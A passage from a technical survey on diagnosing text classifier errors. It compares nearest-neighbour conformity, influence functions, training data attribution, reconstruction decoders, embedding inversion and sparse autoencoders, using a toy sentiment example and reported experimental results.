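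Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, instead look for the important words in the misclassified text. They use deep k-nearest neighbours, a method that finds the 75 closest training texts at every layer. Each stored text carries the label that the model predicts for it. The share of neighbours with the same predicted label as the test text is its conformity, c(x). The importance of a word is the drop in conformity when someone deletes it:

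importance of word i = c(x) − c(x without word i)

In the toy example with its five original training texts and k = 3, the neighbours of "not good at all" are A, B and D. The classifier labels two of these positive, so the conformity is 2/3. Without "good", the vector is (0, 1), the neighbours are D, A and C, and the conformity falls to 1/3. Without "not", the neighbours are A, B and C, and the conformity stays at 2/3. "Good" therefore has an importance of 1/3 and "not" has none, which matches how the head works. With gold labels in place of predictions, both words would score 1/3, because the gold label of "not bad" is positive. Explaining the model therefore requires storing its own predictions.

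Wallace and colleagues tested the method on networks that predate BERT. Replacing the usual output with a neighbour vote barely changed accuracy, for example from 86.7% to 86.6% on film reviews. In a 20-word review, conformity highlighted 3.65 words on average, while the same deletion test using the model's confidence highlighted 5.79. Conformity also gave better results on misleading words. In 66 favourable reviews, they replaced "great" with a phrase such as "terribly impressive". When they ranked the words from most negative to most positive, "terribly" had an average rank of 7.9 by conformity and 1.68 by confidence.

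It is doubtful whether this makes conformity more faithful. If the original output layer does respond to "terribly" as a negative word, the confidence method describes that layer correctly, while conformity describes the neighbour vote that replaced it. Judging word importance by human intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two. Conformity also misses words in repetitive texts. If a review praises a film in four ways, deleting one leaves the neighbours' labels unchanged, so no word may seem to matter.

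Another option is to find which coordinates of the vector determine the vote. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) study two such explanations in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. A sufficient reason is a set of coordinates whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the others take. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby vector with a different label. With k = 1 and the five original texts, sentiment alone is a sufficient reason for the toy error, because "good plot" is closer than either negative text as long as sentiment stays at 1.

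The closest counterfactual is more surprising, because making the vote negative requires lowering negation from 1 to just below 0.5 as well as sentiment from 1 to just below 0. Less negation makes the vote more negative because the only training text with "not" is favourable, so the vote relies on the same spurious cue as the refitted head.

Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But when the distance is Euclidean and k is fixed, there are fast algorithms for finding the closest counterfactual and a sufficient reason from which no coordinate can be removed. The larger obstacle for text is that the coordinates of a real hidden representation have no names, so an engineer would learn very little from a list of 40 important coordinates out of 768.

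### Influence functions

The direct way to learn whether a training text contributed to an error is to remove the text, retrain the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines an example's influence as this change. Measuring it for every training text would take one training run per text, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls typically infeasible. To avoid retraining, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics that estimates the change.

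Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied it to BERT. Their score for training text i, before they rescale it across the training set, amounts to

influence of i = ∇L(x′, ŷ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss L measures how badly the model's output fits a label, and its gradient ∇L lists how the loss changes with each model weight. The first gradient is for the misclassified text x′ with its predicted label ŷ, and the second is for the training text with its gold label. The Hessian H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights. Removing a training text with positive influence should lower the model's confidence in its wrong prediction, and removing one with negative influence should raise it.

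Leaving out H gives a cheaper measure, the product of the two gradients. For a linear head with two labels, it is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)(p′ − ŷ)(hᵢ · h′)

where p is the predicted probability of the positive label, and the labels are 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The last factor is ordinary dot-product similarity. The other two measure how far the head is from each label, so a training text that the head already classifies with confidence contributes little. Turning the toy scores into probabilities with the logistic function gives these values for "not good at all":

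| | Text | Gold label | Squared distance | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good plot | positive | 1 | 0.07 |
| B | good, good fun | positive | 2 | 0.06 |
| C | bad plot | negative | 5 | 0.07 |
| D | not bad | positive | 4 | 0 |
| E | bad, bad acting | negative | 10 | 0.06 |
| F | not good | negative | 0 | −0.39 |

C supports the wrong prediction as much as A does, although it is far away and has the opposite label. This makes sense because "bad plot" also teaches the head to rely on sentiment. A nearest-neighbour search would probably miss C. F is the closest text but also the strongest evidence against the prediction, so the sign matters more than the distance here.

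Theory guarantees accurate estimates from influence functions only when a model's loss has a simple bowl shape, and BERT's does not. Han and colleagues therefore checked the estimates by retraining. When they removed the 10% of training texts that most supported a prediction, BERT's confidence in it fell by an average of 6.00 points on film reviews and 11.62 on sentence pairs. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.67 points on the reviews and hardly changed it on the pairs. Removing the texts that most opposed a prediction raised confidence by only 0.17 points on the reviews and 2.01 on the pairs. For BERT, the method therefore seems better at finding texts that support a mistake than texts that might have prevented it.

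Han and colleagues also compared influence with saliency, which scores each word of the input by the gradient. On film reviews, training texts containing the most salient word tended to have more influence, but on sentence pairs they tended to have less. Evidence from words and evidence from training texts can therefore conflict, especially where the label depends on how words interact.

### Comparing influence with plain similarity

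Influence functions are slow to compute. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) needed about five minutes per test text when they included BERT's top five layers, or six days for a test set of 1,821 film reviews. Finding nearest neighbours for the whole set took about 0.2 seconds. Restricting influence functions to the final linear layer cut the time to under 0.01 seconds per text and gave a similar ranking of the training examples.

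Similarity and gradient methods produced rankings of the training texts that correlated only modestly. To see which ranking was more useful, the researchers removed the top 50 or 500 training texts for each of 50 test texts and retrained the model. The table shows the average change in the probability of the originally predicted label for film reviews (SST) and sentence pairs (MNLI).

| Method of choosing texts | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
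|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest by dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

Neighbours do about as well as influence functions on the film reviews. On the sentence pairs, they do better when 50 texts are removed and worse when 500 are. This is reassuring for anyone without the compute for influence functions. But removing the 50 nearest film reviews by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 at random. The three or five neighbours a person might read are therefore unlikely to have determined the label by themselves, and are better understood as samples from a larger group of training texts that together support it.

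Finding the training examples relevant to an error requires the classifier's own vectors. BERT often predicts entailment when two sentences share many words, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether the training pairs retrieved for 1,000 such errors also had high word overlap. With BERT's own vectors, the nearest training pair by Euclidean distance had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for a random pair and 0.43 for the top pair by influence functions. With vectors from Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose model, the overlap was 0.39. Such vectors can be used to find texts on similar subjects, but here they did not retrieve pairs with the high word overlap that this classifier had learned to associate with entailment.

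One sanity check is to repeat the search with an untrained copy of the model. If the ranking barely changes, the neighbours reflect the texts or the network's design rather than what the classifier learned. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found that some measures failed this test, with correlations above 0.7 between the two rankings on two datasets. The paper recommends the cosine similarity between gradients, the only measure that met all its minimal requirements. However, on film reviews and sentence pairs, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found correlations close to zero for plain similarity too, so it also passes the test on this kind of data.

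### Recent work on training data attribution

Researchers now call tracing outputs to training examples "training data attribution", and much of the recent work concerns large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested whether methods could trace a text to training texts of the same class. Similarity between hidden representations beat influence functions on all three benchmarks. Fine-tuning tends to group these representations by class, which weakens this evidence. But on two of the benchmarks, models fine-tuned on the examples chosen by similarity also performed better, which is harder to explain by that grouping.

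In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. Searching for those documents by the similarity of their last-layer vectors at the final token performed poorly in every setting, while simple word matching did well. Most gradient methods also struggled. Only a few tokens held the evidence for a fact, and averaging over the whole document obscured it.

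Part of the problem was the factor that measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. Once a model has learned a token well, the token's gradient is close to zero, even if that token carries the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, these changes raised the share of correct documents that a gradient method found from 0.01 to 1. Removing the factor for both texts in the toy head would leave only the dot product, with a minus sign when the training label differs from the prediction.

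These experiments involved producing an answer, so their results may not fully apply to classifiers, whose mistakes may have many weak sources rather than the few clear ones behind an invented fact. Still, they suggest dividing long training texts into passages before searching, and comparing the results with those of an ordinary keyword search.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, often agreed on which of two training texts mattered more. Methods from different families agreed much less, and this held across models. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using a low-compute method from one family to shortlist candidates for a high-compute method from another. This counts against retrieving 100 neighbours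 and computing influence only for those. In the toy example, that shortlist might well leave out C. Schoenegger and Roth also studied text generation and note that classification could differ.

Agreement with influence functions would not prove much. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples. Granularity is also as much of a problem for influence as for similarity, because even good estimates leave the reader to work out the reason for the error. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence estimates to find training examples that made models behave worse, but reached no convincing hypothesis about what those examples had in common.

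Other methods consider training texts as a group. If a model can learn the same cue from ten reviews, removing any one of them changes little, so each seems unimportant. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a whole subset by how much more uncertain the model would become about the text being explained if that subset were removed. This favours varied subsets over near-duplicates, which often fill a list of nearest neighbours. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compares the training set with a baseline dataset instead of removing one example at a time, and reports better results at finding mislabelled examples.

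### Letting the neighbours decide the label

Changing the classifier can make the nearest training examples the cause of its predictions. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) keep the trained model's hidden representations but replace its head with a simpler method, such as a nearest-neighbour vote, so the examples shown to the user are the ones that determined the label. They also tried a decision tree, which takes a vote among the training texts that follow the same path through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a method that assigns each text the label of the closest cluster.

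The neighbour vote was about as accurate as the original head. With DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, it scored 0.96 points higher on a set of toxic and harmless statements and 0.77 points lower on sentence pairs. But its recall on the toxic statements was 5.63 points lower, so it missed more of them.

Su and colleagues state that these explanations are faithful to the new classifier, not the original one. The explanations cannot show why the old head made a mistake, but comparing the two classifiers can help to locate its source. If the neighbour vote gets the text right, as in the toy example with F, the hidden representation contained enough information and the head is the likely cause. If both classifiers are wrong, the representation or the training data is the first place to check.

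A neighbour vote also makes it easy to test the effect of removing training texts, because it needs no retraining. For each test text, Su and colleagues searched for a set of training texts whose removal would change its label. They found a set for every test text, and removing it always changed the label. They also applied an earlier method, based on influence functions, to a linear head. It proposed a set for 27% of the toxicity texts and 90% of the sentence pairs. Removing these sets changed the label for nearly all of those toxicity texts, but for under 1% of the sentence pairs.

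However, the sets for the neighbour vote were large, with a median of 211 texts for the toxicity data and 77.5 for the sentence pairs. That many examples are too hard to take in as a reason for one decision. Showing only the closest few would be easier to follow but would leave out most of what determined the label. The toy example has a similar problem without F, because the weighted vote on "not good at all" turns negative only after A, B and D are removed, which leaves no positive texts. With F in the training set, removing F alone changes the vote, so one short text is a complete explanation.

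These removals affect only the vote. The model learned its hidden representations from all the training texts, including the removed ones, and Su and colleagues held those representations fixed throughout. If a mislabelled review had distorted the representations during fine-tuning, deleting it from the vote would not undo the distortion. Finding that kind of influence still requires retraining the whole classifier.

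## Reconstructing the text that the classifier kept

Reconstruction explains an error using the misclassified text itself, whereas a nearest-neighbour search uses other texts. A second model, called a decoder, is used to reconstruct the original text from the classifier's hidden representation. Words that reappear probably left some trace in that representation, while the classifier may have dropped those that are missing. The explanation is therefore a word or short phrase, which is smaller than a training example and easier to connect to a cause. For example, if the decoder turned "not good at all" into "good", this would suggest that the classifier had lost the negation.

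Two early designs, SIFT from 2019 and ClaDec from 2022, used classifiers much smaller than today's. Later methods have better decoders, but it is still hard to tell which parts of the reconstructed text reflect information the classifier kept and which parts the decoder added.

### Decoding a layer of the frozen classifier

ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder, is the easier of the two to follow. Schneider and Vlachos (2022) developed it for images in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*. The trained classifier's weights stay fixed. A program runs each training image X through the classifier and stores h, the output of the layer being examined. The decoder D then learns to rebuild X from h.

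If the result lacks a detail, either the classifier dropped it or the decoder was too weak to restore it. To distinguish the two, Schneider and Vlachos also train an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture. Its encoder has no labels to predict, so it can keep whatever helps to reproduce the image. If only the ordinary autoencoder recovers the detail, the classifier dropped it. If both reconstructions lack it, the architecture or the data may be the cause.

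The decoder's objective is

loss = (1 − α) · Σ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² + α · ℓ(C(X̂), Y)

where X̂ = D(h) is the reconstruction. The first term adds up the squared differences between pixels. The second feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier C and measures how badly the output fits the true label Y. A user sets α between 0 and 1. At 0 the decoder only copies, and at 1 it produces images that nobody can recognise.

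For explaining errors, α = 0 is probably the safest choice. The second term rewards reconstructions that the classifier labels correctly, so it could train the decoder to correct the mistake that someone wants to see. Text also needs a different first term, because words can't be subtracted like pixel values. The usual replacement is the negative log probability that the decoder assigns to each original token.

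In the toy example, a decoder that returns the shortest text with the vector (1, 1) turns "not good at all" into "not good". No decoder could recover "at all" except by guessing, because those words do not change the vector.

Decoding from the score alone gives a different result. The simplest decoder multiplies the score s by a fixed vector r, which least squares fits to the training texts A to E:

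r = Σ sᵢhᵢ / Σ sᵢ² = (11, −1) / 11 = (1, −0.09)

The test text has a score of 1, so its reconstruction is (1, −0.09), which is close to "good". The hidden representation still contained the negation, but the head removed it.

An ordinary autoencoder of the same size also has to compress each vector into one number. The best linear one projects the vectors onto the direction (0.995, −0.099), which gives the smallest reconstruction error over the five training texts.

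| What the decoder receives | Reconstruction of (1, 1) | Closest words |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden representation | (1, 1) | not good |
| The classifier's score | (1, −0.09) | good |
| One number from an ordinary autoencoder | (0.89, −0.09) | good |

The ordinary autoencoder loses the negation too. Only one of the five training texts contains "not", so the autoencoder reconstructs them better by using its single number to encode sentiment. Under ClaDec's rule, we then cannot attribute the loss to the classifier, even though its head does ignore negation. The comparison is therefore cautious and may miss losses that the classifier causes, particularly of rare words. Comparing two layers of the same classifier is more informative here.

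The control text "Not fun at all" has a score of 0, so the score decoder returns (0, 0) and loses the negation again. The classifier still gets this text right, so the missing "not" explains the earlier error only together with the "good" that remained.

### Testing whether the reconstructions are faithful

Schneider and Vlachos measure fidelity by training two new classifiers, one on ClaDec's reconstructions and one on those of the ordinary autoencoder:

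ΔAcc = accuracy with ClaDec's reconstructions − accuracy with the autoencoder's

They reason that a good classifier keeps the information that matters for its task, so its reconstructions should be better training data for that task, even if they look less like the originals. The table shows results for two kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Network and layer | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Reconstruction loss, autoencoder | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, autoencoder |
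|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, second to last | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| VGG, last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |
| ResNet, second to last | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| ResNet, last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |

ClaDec passes the test at most layers but fails at the last one, which is closest to the label and so matters most for explaining an error. The measure also relies on true labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. A faithful reconstruction of a misclassified text should look like the wrong class, so it would make a poor training example when paired with its true label. A positive ΔAcc is therefore reasonable evidence about a classifier's average behaviour but weak evidence about its errors.

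Low reconstruction loss is no better a guide. In another experiment, a classifier's loss rose from 5.4 with random weights to 6.1 after 64 rounds of training. Random layers preserve much of the input, and training discards some of it while keeping what helps predict the labels.

Schneider and Vlachos used the method to trace an error in which a classifier misclassified a handwritten 9 as a 7. They decoded the classifier's layers in turn. At the third-to-last layer, the image still looked like a 9, though its loop had a gap. The gap was wider at the next layer, and at the last layer the digit was a 7. An engineer could decode a text classifier's layers in the same way to look for the one at which "not" disappears.

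Schneider and Vlachos also showed pairs of original and reconstructed images to 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about neural networks. Only about 2% of their 295 descriptions were incorrect. However, the task was to describe what had changed, not to work out why a classifier had failed. One participant could not tell what an original image showed but easily recognised the reconstruction as a dress. This illustrates a risk with decoders, which tend to replace unusual details with typical ones. A text decoder can similarly substitute likely words, and readers cannot tell from a fluent sentence which words were substituted.

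### Letting the classifier rewrite the text

Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) describe SIFT, short for Susceptibility Identification through Fine-Tuning, in *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?* They first trained a text autoencoder until it reproduced 99% of the tokens in their datasets. They then passed its output to a frozen classifier and adjusted the autoencoder's decoder to lower the classifier's loss. In its basic form, this second step doesn't reward copying the original, so the decoder can replace words that the classifier ignores.

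The difficulty is that a text consists of separate words. A small change in the decoder's weights usually leaves its choice of word the same, so there is no useful gradient to pass back. Pfeiffer and colleagues get round this with the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator. If the decoder gives word j the probability pⱼ, then

ỹⱼ = exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σ exp((log pᵥ + gᵥ) / τ), summing over all words v

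Each g is random noise, equal to −log(−log u) for a random number u between 0 and 1. The temperature τ, set to 0.9, controls how close the result comes to a single choice.

Suppose the decoder gives "good" a probability of 0.6, "bad" 0.3 and "film" 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. The formula turns these into 0.33, 0.65 and 0.03. On the forward pass, the classifier receives only the word with the highest value, "bad". On the backward pass, the program uses the gradient of the smooth mixture of all three words, as if the classifier had received that instead. This gradient is approximate, and Pfeiffer and colleagues found the training extremely sensitive to its settings.

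They compared three classifiers on SST-2, the set of film reviews, and got quite different rewrites. One review originally ended "a 'b' for boring".

| Classifier | How it combines words | End of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Deep averaging network | Averages the word vectors | b b b boring boring boring boring |
| Convolutional network | Keeps the strongest response of each filter | on on on in in 'an 'a boring |
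| Recurrent network | Processes the words in order | b b of boring boring |

These differences make sense because repeating a strong word raises an average but adds nothing when only the strongest response counts. The decoder for the convolutional network therefore fills the space with prepositions. The recurrent network's rewrites also contain many markers for unknown words, which the network may have learned to skip. The toy classifier adds up its word vectors, so a decoder could raise the score by 1 with each extra "good".

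But the patterns did not carry over well to PubMed, a set of sentences from medical abstracts. The averaging network's rewrites had 93 percentage points more nouns than the originals on the film reviews and 9 points fewer on PubMed. The convolutional network's rewrites had 14 points less punctuation than the originals on the reviews and 78 points more on PubMed. The rewrites therefore depend on the data as much as on the classifier's design.

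### Rewriting a text to get the opposite label

To look for spurious cues, Pfeiffer and colleagues relabelled every text of one class as another and trained SIFT's decoder to rewrite the texts so that the frozen classifier would assign them the new label. An extra loss kept each rewrite close to the original by penalising the cosine distance between their average word vectors.

For the recurrent network, "a bad, embarrassing movie" became "a good, unexpected movie", and "deadly boring" became "deadly hilarious". For the averaging network, the only change to one favourable review was the word "however" added at the end, an unexpected cue worth following up.

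They then compared the most frequent words in the recurrent network's rewrites with the words most closely associated with the target label in the training data. They measured this association by pointwise mutual information, which is how much more often a word and a label occur together than expected by chance. For SNLI, the set of sentence pairs from earlier sections, the classifier was an older model designed for pairs.

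| Target label | Words tied to it in the data | Frequent words in the rewrites | Rewrites that got the label | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | best, love, fun | but, come, it | 98% | 0.49 |
| SST-2, negative | too, bad, n't | nothing, awkward, lacking | 98% | 0.54 |
| PubMed, objective | compare, investigate, evaluate | to, whether, clarify | 98% | 0.40 |
| PubMed, conclusion | should, suggest, findings | larger, confirm, concluded | 99% | 0.00 |
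| SNLI, contradiction | nobody, cats, sleeping | sitting, cave, women | 70% | 0.37 |

The correlations for SST-2 suggest that the classifier had learned many of the associations in its data. Pfeiffer and colleagues interpret the near-zero correlation for PubMed conclusions as a possible success too, because the autoencoder's earlier training may have supplied relevant words that the labelled data did not single out. This could be true, and "concluded" is a sensible word to associate with conclusions. But a list of random words would also have a correlation near zero. If both high and low correlations are taken as evidence that the method works, the correlation cannot be used to test it.

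The success rates are better evidence because a rewrite is an intervention on the text. A 99% success rate means that the changes together determined the label. It does not show which change mattered, because SIFT alters many words at once. To find out, an engineer can put each new word into the original text separately and run the classifier again.

For the toy error, a decoder asked to rewrite "not good at all" so that the classifier labels it negative could return "not bad at all", which scores −1. A person would read the original as a complaint and the rewrite as mild praise, so the classifier gets both wrong. Comparing the two makes it fairly obvious that the classifier ignores "not".

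Real rewrites are seldom so clean. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence described adults and children on a small red train, and the second was "there are people on the train". SIFT changed the end of the first sentence to "train on on sleeping on on", and the classifier now labelled the pair a contradiction. This is consistent with "sleeping" being a known cue for that label. However, the new sentence is nonsense, so the pair has no correct label. A classifier may also react to strings unlike anything in its training data in ways it never would to normal text.

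### Sampling many texts from one vector

Later work has tried to make reconstructions easier to obtain and harder to misread. *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (2021) trains an image classifier and a decoder together, so that the classifier learns representations that the decoder can turn back into inputs. Because the classifier is no longer frozen, the explanation describes the new model and cannot show why an existing one made its mistake. The neighbour vote of Su and colleagues has the same limitation.

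A more useful change for error analysis is to ask for many texts. In *InversionView* (2024), Huang, Panwar and colleagues define the information in a vector by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same vector. For a vector z, they look for every input x that satisfies

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

where f(x) is the vector the model computes for x, D is a distance and ε is a small threshold. A decoder proposes candidates, and some added noise makes them more varied. The program runs each candidate through the original model and checks its distance from z. What all the accepted texts share is what the vector records, and what differs between them is what the model has forgotten.

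This solves much of the problem of a decoder that guesses. In the toy example, "not good at all", "not good" and "not bad, good, good" all have the vector (1, 1). A decoder that returned only "not good" would hide that a favourable text has the same vector. Seeing all three lets a reader work out that "at all" doesn't affect the vector and that the vector doesn't record which word "not" applies to. The set of texts with the same score also includes "good plot", so the score doesn't preserve the negation either.

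Huang and colleagues tested the method on a small model that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. In one case the letter was "g" and the count was 3. Partway through the first layer, the accepted strings all had "g" as the letter to count, but some contained three and others four. By the end of the layer, only strings with a count of 3 remained. In the second layer, at the position that produces the answer, the count was still 3 but the letter varied. To confirm this account, they replaced activations with those from a slightly different string, and the answer changed.

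The check guarantees that every accepted text belongs in the set, but the decoder may miss some kinds of text that belong there. If it never generates "not bad, good, good", the vector will seem to contain more information than it does. The researcher also has to choose ε, and a real sentence has far more possible variants than a string of three letters.

Other recent methods reconstruct the activation instead of the text, using a small set of features or a description in words. Like reconstructed text, these descriptions can contain guesswork. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the usual training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

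### Decoding the region that belongs to a label

Sometimes an engineer has no access to the hidden representations, or even to a description of the labels. In *Label Forensics* (2025), Du, Yang and colleagues try to work out what a label means from the classifier's answers alone. A language model writes sentences around words from a dictionary database, and a program keeps those to which the classifier assigns that label. A separate encoder-decoder turns each sentence into a vector, adds random noise and writes a new sentence from the result.

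The sampling radius of s is the largest amount of noise at which at least a chosen share of the new sentences, such as 70%, keep the label. The program finds it by trying different amounts and narrowing the range. It then scores each sentence by

R(s) = radius + λ · (similarity to its own label's centre) + γ · (1 − similarity to the nearest other label's centre)

where λ and γ set the weight of each part. The sentences with the highest scores become the label's prototypes. Finally, a language model suggests short descriptions, and a second model checks how many prototypes support each one.

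Du and colleagues tried this on five classifiers. They sampled 100 new sentences for each label, and an average of 92.24% kept that label, from 86.6% for a five-level sentiment classifier to 96% for a spam filter. These figures are high partly because the method selects sentences that keep their label under noise. We can learn little from them about how much of the range of texts that receive each label the prototypes cover.

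The descriptions varied in quality. Those for an emotion classifier were nearly perfect, such as "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. But the method described spam as "irrationality, trustlessness", harmless messages as "brightness, cleanliness", and very negative sentiment as "theft, fraud". The last description might be an artefact of the generated sentences, or the classifier might classify any text that mentions crime as a bad review. Running the classifier on a few favourable reviews of heist films could test this.

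The method also made a convincing and perhaps correct guess about the general type of an undocumented classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One label was associated with critical sentences and the other with supportive ones. The numerical evidence was weaker, because the first label had a similarity of 0.36 to "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier but also 0.31 to "harmless" in a spam filter.

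Unlike ClaDec, Label Forensics decodes vectors from its own encoder rather than from the classifier, so they cannot show what the classifier kept of a text. It explains a label as a whole, and its preference for stable examples can steer it away from errors. If the noise acted directly on the toy vectors, "good, good fun" would have a radius of 3.8 and "not good" a radius of 1.9. The prototypes for "positive" would probably read as plain praise, with no sign that the label also covers some complaints.

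### When almost the whole text comes back

ClaDec and SIFT are most informative when something goes missing or changes. Research on embedding inversion, which tries to recover private texts from their vectors, suggests that surprisingly little may go missing. Vec2Text, a method from 2023, generates a text, computes its vector and uses the difference from the target vector to correct the text. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the original experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). Vec2Text recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly from one search model's vectors. With a different model and passages of about 81 tokens, it recovered only 8% exactly, although most of the individual words were right.

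Some of this success may come from what the decoder has learned about language. Vec2Text had a token F1 of 84 out of 100 on the 81-token passages but 6 on difficult passwords, even though the passwords averaged only 11 tokens. Either the vectors store random strings poorly, or the decoder relies on patterns found in ordinary text.

Hidden representations inside language models can also reveal the input text. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed a paragraph about a snowboarding event almost word for word from the sixth layer of BERT. In *Rep2Text* (2025), Zhao, He and colleagues used only the last token's vector, which is what a linear head receives in many newer classifiers. They recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages, and recovered the topic better than the wording. Longer passages were harder to reconstruct.

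Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a stronger result for models in which each token draws only on those before it. Under standard training, two different prompts almost surely get different vectors at the last token. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with matching vectors. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, although it needed the vectors at every position. They conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails on such a model, the vectors still contain the information.

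So in the models that the theorem covers, when a decoder cannot recover a word, information about the word is probably still in the vector but too faint or too mixed up with other content for that decoder to find. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest prompts had vectors only 0.001 apart. An exact search can use such a small difference, but a classification head may give it almost no weight. Truncation, however, removes words for good, and the toy classifier discards word order.

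A word can also be missing from a reconstruction because the search failed to find it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 35% of 10-token web texts exactly from GPT-2's hidden representations with a short, narrow search, and 97.5% with a longer, wider one. Most failures involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. "Not" is a common function word, so its absence from a reconstruction is weak evidence that the classifier dropped it. Their program detects most mistakes by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the resulting vectors with the original ones. The same check would be worth adding to ClaDec or any other decoder.

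A decoder can recover words that the classifier did not use. If it can recover nearly the whole text, it will do so for both errors and correct predictions, so the reconstruction explains neither. Decoding closer to the output helps somewhat. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They could predict almost every property of a scene from the hidden representations, whereas the scores for "yes" and "no" mainly held information that affects the answer. But with more of the output scores, they could also recover details that the question had not asked about.

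The words in a reconstruction therefore need a further test, such as deleting each one in turn. In the toy example, the decoder recovers both "not" and "good", but the earlier interventions on the vector showed that only "good" affects the label.

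## Reconstructing activations through features or sentences

A decoder that rebuilds a text may add likely words based on information the classifier did not keep. An autoencoder can rebuild the classifier's vector instead, which is easier to check because a program can compare the two vectors number by number. The autoencoder first converts the vector into a restricted form that serves as the explanation. This form is a short list of active features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a paragraph of English in a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the features mean anything to a person or that the paragraph is true, and much of the recent research is about this problem.

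### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns a hidden representation h into a longer vector z, and its decoder turns z into an approximation of the original, ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The weights W and offsets b come from training. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. A common choice, TopK, keeps only the k largest.

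Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the training loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. Ω(z) penalises vectors with many active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. TopK already limits the number of active features, so its second term is usually used instead to revive "dead" features, which no longer activate on any input.

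Suppose an SAE for the toy classifier has three features, "good", "bad" and "not", which add (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). It rebuilds the vector of "not good at all", (1, 1), exactly from "good" and "not", each with a strength of 1. If k is 1, the SAE has to drop one of them, which gives a squared error of 1. If it drops "not", an engineer might conclude that the classifier had lost the negation, even though the negation is missing only from the SAE's reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

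The loss does not reward features that people can understand. Someone has to name each feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts in which it is strongest. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a name weak evidence if it rests only on such examples. It becomes more credible if it predicts whether the feature will be active in new texts, including near misses. For a feature named "negation", an engineer could try "never" and "hardly", which should activate it, and "knot" and "note", which should not. This check is worthwhile because, in one study they cite, SAEs trained on language models with random weights had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models in several settings.

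### Ranking features by a type of error

SAEfarer is an interactive tool for exploring a classifier's errors through sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated it on a BERT model that sorts articles from the standard AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They stored each token's 768-number vector at one layer and trained an SAE with 6,144 features, at most 8 of which can be active for any token. The unit of explanation is therefore one feature active on one token, and a 50-token article can have up to 400 such pairs.

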